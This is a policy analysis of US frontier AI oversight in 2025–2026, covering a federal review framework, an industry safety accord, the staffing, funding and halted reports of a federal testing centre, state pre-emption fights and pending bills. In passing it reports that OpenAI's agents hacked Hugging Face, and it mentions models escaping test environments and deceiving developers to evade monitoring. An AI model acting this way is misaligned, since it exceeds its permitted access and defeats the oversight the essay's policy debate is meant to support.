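The White House met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that it was complete but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House invited companies to discuss it the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but not public.

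The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the rules of the review process. A developer outside the discussions can't easily plan a launch without knowing how long a review lasts, who sees the results and how to challenge a decision.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. They probably understood the practical problems best, because their models might be covered. They are also among the companies that would gain most from rules that suit large developers, a danger Vance had warned of in Paris.

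The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. The order makes no such exception, and the case for one is weak on safety grounds. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the 30 days before its release are the last chance to act. The exclusion does relatively little harm while the best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier in hacking, and it spares small developers and academics a review they might struggle to complete. But it will become a serious gap if an open-weight model reaches the level of hacking ability that alarmed officials in Mythos.

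GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, should have been an early test of the framework. But there is no clear public record of whether the NSA designated the model as covered, how long officials had it, or whether they asked for changes. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the framework has made decisions more orderly than they were in June.

### What the companies promised in September

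On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The document has four points, as described by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The companies promised to:

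- adopt controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment;
- monitor their systems internally, and give the responsible staff enough power to prevent models from hacking;
- have independent auditors assess them;
- have an independent committee of the board review reports on the controls.

These promises cover more of AI safety than the June order does, including alignment and a company's conduct before it releases anything. Internal monitoring might catch a model that breaks out of a test environment during training, but a review just before launch would not.

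A recent case showed why the staff's power matters. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the incident set off the latest push for safety measures. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months earlier and that the company had ignored them. A board committee might have acted on those warnings had it seen them, but it would have depended on executives to pass them on.

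Nobody announced any means of enforcing the promises. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, although the center's staff had been examining OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for about two years. He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers and so might have a case against one that broke a public promise to carry out an audit.

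Private lawsuits could add some pressure. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Ropes & Gray had predicted that the June order's voluntary framework could become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a reasonable company. The same could happen to the September promises if enough developers keep them. A plaintiff could then argue that a company without independent audits had been careless by the industry's own standard. That would take years, and it would help only people who could prove they were harmed.

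Reactions to the accord depended on what people thought should come next. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

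### Compulsory in effect, or self-regulation?

In Roytburg and Nolan's article, Dean Ball, by then a critic of the administration, called the June decisions an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime" that officials had built from older legal powers. The administration replies that participation is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out licensing.

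Ball and Iwry are right about Anthropic. It lost two models to a government order and got them back after making promises about future ones, and Lutnick can restore the controls. Their description fits OpenAI less closely, because the company agreed to a request and was already cooperating. Still, it accepted terms it disliked while its main rival's model was offline. Google, Meta and xAI have had no comparable public case, though they know what happened to Anthropic.

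The doubtful legal basis of the Anthropic letter barely weakens the threat. A company that challenges such a letter in court must withdraw its model from foreign users while it waits for a ruling, or risk criminal penalties. A lawsuit can easily outlast the few months in which a frontier model is most valuable. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the decision but complied the same day.

But this pressure has so far concerned only hacking. No known federal action has held up a model because it deceived its testers, helped with biology or behaved unpredictably inside the company. The government left alignment to self-regulation under the September accord, which lets companies arrange their own audits and has no announced penalty for failing them.

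Anthropic wanted something firmer than either. While objecting to Lutnick's letter, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The present arrangements meet little of that description and do not yet amount to a safety regime. The threshold for review is classified, no published rule specifies which test result would delay a model, and a developer has no known way to appeal other than suing.

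The government also did not retreat from reviewing models before release. AISI could describe a problem to a developer and hope for a repair, but in 2026 the government kept two companies' best models from most of their customers until it was satisfied, which is more power over releases than Biden's officials ever used. The administration has used this power case by case against one danger, which is consistent with the view that federal safety policy narrowed to national security.

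## Is the testing center independent, funded and open?

The center's staff tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before the government lifted its restrictions in the summer of 2026, so a small office inside NIST had a part in decisions worth a lot of money. In the same months, the center lost two directors, and the White House told it to stop publishing reports on models. By October, White House officials planned to take charge of some of its senior staff.

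There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the center's test results. But a testing office can lose its independence in other ways, for example if officials dismiss its director over a past employer, or if it has to borrow computing power from the developers whose models it tests.

### Ten million dollars a year

The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In July, Transformer reported a smaller funding gap, with the UK institute receiving almost six times as much as the center and employing more than three times as many staff. If both comparisons use $10 million as the center's budget, the UK institute's budget is either about $80 million or a little under $60 million. Exchange rates or differences in what was counted could explain the discrepancy. By Transformer's figures,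 the UK institute also has more money per employee, which matters because long tests of frontier models need computing power as well as people.

Ten million dollars is not much for the center's work. It would pay for three to 13 of the university projects in AI Forge, based on their reported value. The AI Action Plan gave the center more tasks without setting a budget for them.

A single annual figure can't show whether the center's funding has risen or fallen since January 2025. The change in its headcount is also unclear. AISI escaped the worst of the dismissals that NIST planned in early 2025, and ABC News mentions later departures, but the people who left may have been replaced. The evidence therefore supports the complaint that the center is underfunded better than the complaint that Trump cut it.

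The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year for the center, twice the present amount but only a quarter to a third of its British counterpart's budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

OpenAI has asked for the center to have more money and support. Companies don't usually want their inspectors to be better funded, but the center finds flaws free of charge and cannot block a product. Anthropic has promised staff and computing power to help with government tests. This help is useful, and developers know their own systems best. But if the center can't run a long test without it, the company being tested can influence how thorough the test is.

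### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the center hired Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, as its director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote that many people believed the same (Khanna (2026)). Earlier that year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose" (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

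A director's ties to a company that the center tests can be a conflict of interest, but officials knew where Burns had worked before they hired him, and they could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic's models. His dismissal within days suggests that someone in the White House objected after the Commerce Department had appointed him. Whatever the motive, researchers at AI companies now have a reason to hesitate before applying, and few people elsewhere have comparable experience with frontier models.

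Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Fall was in charge when the White House stopped the center's public reports, though the timing alone doesn't show why he left. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and still held both jobs in November.

The center kept working through these changes, publishing two reports on Chinese models in July, the month Fall left. But an acting head who also runs a large agency has less time for the job than a permanent director would, and is in a weaker position to argue with the White House over what the center may publish.

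### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the center to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the administration implemented Trump's June order on new models. Gizmodo's summary of the report linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal expected the center to continue evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

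The instruction was also connected to a dispute over who should do the testing. The White House had given the main work on covered frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Some officials told the Journal that this gave a new group work the center was already doing. The newspaper described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A White House spokeswoman responded that implementing Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

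The two explanations for the pause imply different lengths. If the center was waiting for the order to be implemented, the pause might have ended in August, when the White House completed the framework for reviewing new models, but three months later ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. If the reason is the danger of misuse, the pause has no obvious end, because models are likely to keep getting better at hacking.

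The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold some details. A report that explains how a model found a browser flaw could help an attacker do the same. A score on a set of hacking challenges reveals much less, and the UK institute has continued to publish such scores for American models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2024 joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out the British findings on biology, so it is possible to publish a report while withholding some of its results.

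### Questions from Congress

The first known objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. On 30 June he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to let the center publish again "to the extent possible". In the letter, printed in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies that build tests, and also warn American businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models, as the center's work on DeepSeek had done.

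In a point that has had less attention, Budd noted that Trump's order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments of models with developers and researchers. Federal tests are useful mainly because the developer learns what the testers found, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. If the NSA finds a flaw and doesn't tell the developer, the developer can't fix it. There is no public sign that this has happened.

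Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, followed with a letter to Lutnick on 13 August about the center's lack of a permanent leader. He also asked why the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Its July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had left out both subjects. Khanna's question about publication was narrower than Budd's because it concerned what Chinese models tell their users, not what American models can do.

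Earlier that month, a group of Senate Democrats had asked for a "clear public framework" on advanced models in a letter released by the Office of Senator Warner (2026). They were more concerned with rules on access to models than with the center's reports.

Budd wrote to two White House officials, and Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The Senate Democrats wrote to all three and to three other officials. The center was formally part of the Commerce Department, but members of Congress evidently did not agree on who could answer for it.

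### What the center still publishes

The center and NIST have continued to publish guidance on methods, including a November draft on measuring uplift, but information about particular American models has nearly disappeared. ABC News' description of the center as having stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad.

| Kind of publication | January 2025 to May 2026 | June to November 2026 |
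|---|---|---|
| Findings on named American models | Mostly in developers' own documents, or as a comparison for Chinese models | Scores in the GLM-5.2 report; a summary by Anthropic of tests of Fable 5's safeguards |
| Findings on named Chinese models | Reports on DeepSeek (two) and Kimi K2 Thinking | Reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both in July |
| Guidance on methods | Draft on automated benchmarks | Drafts on attacks against AI systems and on uplift |
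| New tests | None identified | DualChem, which Scale AI published |

Guidance helps others test models, but it can't replace the center's findings. A university team could follow every recommendation on measuring uplift and still lack what developers give the center, such as early access and a copy of the model that refuses fewer requests. A hospital choosing between two AI systems needs to know how they performed, and a member of Congress needs test results to judge whether the newest models are dangerous enough to justify a law.

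The halt changed less than it first appears, because the center had already stopped issuing full reports on American models. The main loss was the results that used to appear in developers' system cards. These were a weak substitute for full reports, because independent testing should spare the public from having to rely only on a developer's summary.

### How the government publishes car safety tests

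ABC News compared the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside to study how collisions would affect a human body, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) made the same comparison and noted that credible crash tests depend on someone other than the manufacturer.

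American carmakers certify for themselves that new cars meet federal standards, and they don't need government approval before selling them. Published crash tests are still useful because buyers can compare cars and manufacturers want good results. The center could likewise publish comparable results for American AI models without a licensing system or any new power over their release.

AI models do differ from cars in ways that favour some secrecy. A detailed account of a jailbreak helps people who want to use it, which isn't true of crash test results. A developer can also change its safeguards in a day, so a published result may soon be out of date, and the center would have to pay for another test.

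Access is a harder problem because the government can test a car once it is on sale, but it needs a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model. A company that fears embarrassment might stop cooperating. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI allowed AISI to publish results in 2024 under voluntary agreements, and both still let the UK institute publish its findings. A reasonable compromise would be to publish scores soon after a model's release but withhold the test questions and details of any flaws the developer has not yet fixed.

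The Federation of American Scientists wrote that AI safety claims still "rely entirely" on tests by developers or by outside firms that developers choose. This leaves out the work of the center and the UK institute, but it is nearly true for an American who can read only what the center publishes about American models.

### From the Commerce Department to the White House

White House officials became involved in running the center well before the autumn. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with him, according to a senior Commerce official whose account Reuters repeated from The Information. In May, Transformer noted, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June Cairncross helped stop the public reports.

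On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials, whom it did not name, from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leadership closer to decisions on AI. Such problems were plausible because in June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models while the White House negotiated separately with OpenAI over GPT-5.6, and the center tested for both.

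Two former government officials told ABC News that by November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement keeps the center formally within the Commerce Department but makes it harder to trace who is responsible. A congressional committee that questions Lutnick about a test may learn that someone else decided what to do with the result.

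#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Reuters called Clayton the administration's AI czar, an informal title for an official who coordinates policy across departments. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists other members, including Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel agency. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent.

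Trump told the Force to coordinate federal work so that the United States continues to lead in AI. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. But he did not explain what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. He did not say it could order tests, delay a release or direct the center. The White House later told ABC News that Trump had formally established the Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

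Clayton's other jobs give him more definite authority. As Director of National Intelligence, he oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered frontier models. In late November the administration also chose him to run the White House cyber office, which Cairncross had led, until the Senate votes on Kirsten Davies as permanent director (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). If the center's officials report to that office and not to Cairncross personally, some of them now answer to Clayton.

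### More influence or less freedom?

Critics told ABC News they feared that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on such powerful technology. If the center found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and a company close to the president planned to release that model a week later, officials who favored the release could ask for more tests or withhold the result. They could also exaggerate a modest finding about a company they dislike.

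Burns's dismissal makes the second possibility more plausible, but the center's work on Anthropic's models is evidence against it. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers praised Fable 5's safeguards while the export controls were still in force. A center that shaped its findings to please Anthropic's opponents would be unlikely to do that.

Others think closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A test result is more likely to affect a release if the person reading it can call the president. Kratsios had told Congress in January that the center could use more resources. But by November it still had a reported allocation of $10 million and no permanent director, so its new position had brought little visible benefit beyond access.

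Both predictions could come true, because the White House and the public want different things from the center. Advisers gain influence partly by being discreet, but the public learns to trust a testing laboratory when it publishes results that its superiors may dislike. In the White House, the center could have more influence over which models are released while publishing even less about why.

Moving the center back to the Commerce Department would not by itself make it independent, since AISI had no legal protection there either. The Federation of American Scientists argued that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. It proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies, which would pay through a voluntary fee. This would stop only participating developers from choosing their own auditors, and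 the government would still oversee the clearinghouse.

The UK institute provides a more immediate check, since it often tests the same American models and publishes results. Outsiders usually have only these British results, but if the center released even brief conclusions, they could compare the two and notice a serious disagreement.

The center has kept its access to models and can still influence decisions, so it has not declined as the repudiation view predicted. But it now says much less in public about American models, and White House and intelligence officials have gained control over work that Commerce officials used to direct. These changes fit the view that Washington narrowed safety to national security, although the center's small budget suggests that even its security work has not been a high priority.

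## Did Washington leave anyone able to make binding rules?

The center can find a dangerous ability in a model, but it can't make the developer do anything about it. Only Congress, an agency with legal powers, or a state can do that. The only general federal safety duty on frontier developers was to report on their largest models. That duty ended in January 2025, and nothing had replaced it by December 2026. Meanwhile, the administration tried to stop states from making their own rules. This is the strongest evidence for a retreat, because a government that merely wanted to leave regulation to others would have left the states alone.

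### What the states had done

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier model laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the California and New York measures while they were still bills. Both would have required large developers to publish a document explaining how they assess and reduce risks and how they secure their models. This requirement goes further than Biden's reporting duty because the public can read the documents, but it is much weaker than a licensing requirement.

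Colorado's law requires companies to guard against discrimination when they build or use AI systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job. Trump's officials attacked this law far more often than the three on frontier models.

### Why an executive order can't cancel a state law

Pre-emption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails when the two conflict, but "law" here means the Constitution itself, treaties, statutes, and regulations that agencies make with powers Congress gave them. Congress can pre-empt state rules explicitly in a statute. A court can also find an implied conflict, for example when a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws.

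An executive order does not by itself bind a state legislature or a company in California, so developers still had to obey state laws after Trump signed his order. A president who dislikes a state law can ask Congress to override it, tell an agency to use its existing powers, or challenge the law in court.

With no federal statute on frontier models, the lawyers can't easily argue in court that a state law conflicts with one. The Institute for Law & AI expected them to rely partly on the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine that judges have drawn from Congress's power over trade between states. It forbids states to discriminate against businesses elsewhere or to burden interstate trade excessively. But an effect on business elsewhere is not enough to defeat a state law. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork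 came from other states.

### The December 2025 order

In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". He complained that fifty different sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some try to regulate beyond their own borders. He presented a single standard as a condition of winning a race with America's adversaries. He told officials to act against the most onerous state laws until that standard existed.

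Trump gave federal agencies several tools. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that three of the steps due on 11 March were overdue. In June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

| Tool | What Trump ordered | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | Formed on 9 January 2026; the department has since sided with xAI against two states |
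| List of onerous laws | The Commerce Department to publish it within 90 days | Unpublished in June 2026 |
| Broadband money | Commerce to make states on the list ineligible for part of a federal programme | No notice by June 2026 |
| Other grants | Agencies to consider withholding them unless states drop or suspend conflicting laws | Unclear; the order set no deadline |
| Federal disclosure standard | The Federal Communications Commission to consider one that overrides state rules | Not yet due in June 2026, because the list had to come first |
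| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deception overrides state law | Overdue in April 2026 |
| Legislation | Two White House advisers to recommend a national framework to Congress | Framework released on 20 March 2026 |

The broadband condition could affect a state only if Commerce had put its law on the list, and by June Commerce had listed none. The condition applied to BEAD, a programme that pays for high-speed internet in places that lack it. Trump wanted to deny states with onerous laws the programme's money left over for purposes other than building networks. Even if Commerce had listed a state's law, the order allowed the restriction only as far as federal law permits, and the state could have argued in court that Congress never attached conditions about AI to the money.

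The list was also the part of the order that could have hurt the frontier laws most. Trump told Commerce to identify state laws that compel developers to "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the Constitution. Disclosure requirements are the core of the California and New York laws. A company might argue that a state violates its freedom of speech by making it publish an assessment of its own product's dangers, and a federal finding of such a violation would have helped its case.

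Even if it is never carried out, the threat may have led some nervous legislators to drop their bills. But New York's governor signed that state's frontier AI law little more than a week after Trump issued the order.

### Two cases about xAI

Of these tools, only the lawsuits clearly reached the states. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn Colorado's law, and two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect racial groups or the sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said that laws which "force AI models to produce false results" threaten national and economic security. Axios' *Justice Department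 joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made the same point about "truthful output".

The department has a point about truth when correcting a model would make its predictions worse, but a correction can also make them more accurate. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past lending decisions, and its loan officers used to turn down good applicants from one neighbourhood. The model may predict accurately what those officers would have decided and still be wrong about who will repay. Correcting it would make its output more truthful about repayment, which is what the bank cares about.

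The suit was also a poor test of the December order. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, noted that the department's statement did not mention the new task force and its complaint did not discuss effects on other states. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on a request to suspend it, Jenner & Block reported, but it made no such promise to other companies. Meanwhile, Colorado was rewriting the law, according to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado*.

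In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban. Neither case concerned weapons, hacking or loss of control, so the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would have stayed in force even if xAI had won both outright.

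### One standard, or none?

The administration's best argument is that a developer usually releases one model to the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for the other 49, whose voters have no say. Congress is the natural place to settle that question.

But this argument applies poorly to the frontier laws. A patchwork of rules threatens start-ups most, whereas these laws put their heaviest duties on large developers, defined partly by revenue. The rules also don't conflict much. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw signs of an "emerging consensus" on publishing safety frameworks, though it also observed that the federal government had actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A company that has written one framework can adapt it for a second state at modest cost.

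There was also no national standard for the states to defer to, as Trump conceded by promising to act "until such a national standard exists". If a court had struck down every state frontier law in January 2026, no developer would have had to give any American government a safety plan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety advocacy group, later said in an article that ArcaMax republished that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

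Trump promised a federal standard. He told his advisers not to propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI, but he made no such exception for rules on catastrophic risk.

### Pre-emption in Congress

Congress had already refused to let Trump override state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them. In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee was working on a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation for a budget bill. Senate rules keep most matters unrelated to spending out of such bills, so the committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants from the BEAD program, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The full Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Trump's December order again tied BEAD money to state AI regulation, this time without a vote in Congress.

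The next serious attempt at pre-emption came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would have pre-empted state laws for three years and, in return, placed federal duties on frontier developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks.

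In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum compared the draft's definition of a critical safety incident with the definitions in state law. The federal definition was broader because it did not require anyone to have been harmed. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade control or monitoring, which the state laws include. Depending on how far the pre-emption clause reached, Congress could have replaced a duty to report such deception with one that did not mention it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but still judged it "net-negative" because it overrode so much state law.

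Obernolte and Trahan then proposed a narrower bill. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. The bill dealt with catastrophic risk, which the text published by Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally have left states free to regulate how people use AI. It would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment.

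In September, Senate negotiators were working on a similar exchange that included a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of this became law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

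Some proposals would have given the government less power than it already had. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. He was presumably comparing it with the government's existing export control powers, which Lutnick had used against Anthropic in June. The office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" for a job the law was not designed to do. Lieu has proposed requiring developers to be able to shut their models down.

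### Three bills at the end of 2026

By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier models. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called that last point "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
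|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
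| Sponsors | Trahan; Obernolte has not formally joined | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs; Republican Celeste Maloy |
| Status | Revised bill, not passed | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, which would create a true licensing system. Hashim and colleagues saw the bill as a formal version of what the administration was already doing. They are partly right, since the government decided in June when two companies could release their models. But Trump would have to sign the bill, and his June order explicitly rejected licensing.

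The SAFE AI Act is the broadest proposal. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, promises civil penalties and a "floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before selling them. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended harm to outsiders, so a company in OpenAI's position after its agents hacked Hugging Face could expect to pay for the damage. The center could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep people in charge of AI research. Hashim and colleagues concluded that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Lutnick had left loss of control out of the center's tasks in 2025, and this draft would give the center legal power over that risk.

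Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Trump signed it in June 2027, the main duties would apply from December 2028, a month after the next presidential election.

### What the elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. They can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent, for example to ask why the center stopped publishing or how the NSA decides which models to review. A bill that only cancels state laws now has very little chance of passing.

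A new law is harder. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce all three unless the outgoing Congress passes them within weeks. Each then needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto, which would take many Republican votes. Under his December 2025 order, any national framework must forbid conflicting state laws, but all three bills would leave stronger state laws in force. He might accept that in exchange for something else. His administration changed its position on AI risk considerably after Mythos appeared in April 2026, and in early December its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. But the deadline doesn't make the companies' September promise to accept audits enforceable.

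The states kept the power to make binding rules and three of them used it, so the repudiation view is wrong about the result. It is right that, from December 2025 until at least the following spring, the administration wanted fewer binding rules from anyone. Federal officials had no general safety rules to enforce and relied on export controls when a model alarmed them, which fits the view that safety narrowed to national security.

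## Did the United States leave international AI safety work?

The United States did not leave international AI safety work altogether, though that seemed likely when it refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025. The center stayed in the network of government testing institutes that AISI had helped to found in November 2024. It hosted one of the network's meetings and wrote the draft on which the network's first guidance is mainly based. Trump's officials repeatedly rejected international rules on AI, but in September 2026 they agreed to regular talks with China on AI risks.

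### A network that also dropped "safety"

Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the network (2024) described its members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to "minimize harm". The members wanted to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

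In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS AI research conference, and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the pace of AI development and the group's long-term priorities, and stressed that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. The news service MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). American officials may have pushed for the new name, but the British announcement mentions no pressure, and Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name before the United States did.

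The work changed along with the name. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which the UK institute listed in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, among other things, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, estimate their uncertainty, and consider different languages. The center's own results for DeepSeek in Chinese and English had shown the practical value of considering different languages.

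Fifteen months after the network began as a way to minimise harm, its members still could not agree on whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing a test measures could lead to real harm. For a test of hacking ability, a risk model might specify who would use the AI model, against what targets, and which steps they could not manage without it. Some participants pointed out that many evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks, don't measure risk at all.

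### What American staff contributed

The center's work is better evidence of US involvement than membership alone, since a country can remain a member without doing anything. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that the center hosted the San Diego meeting and that the members' consensus reflected many of the center's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2.

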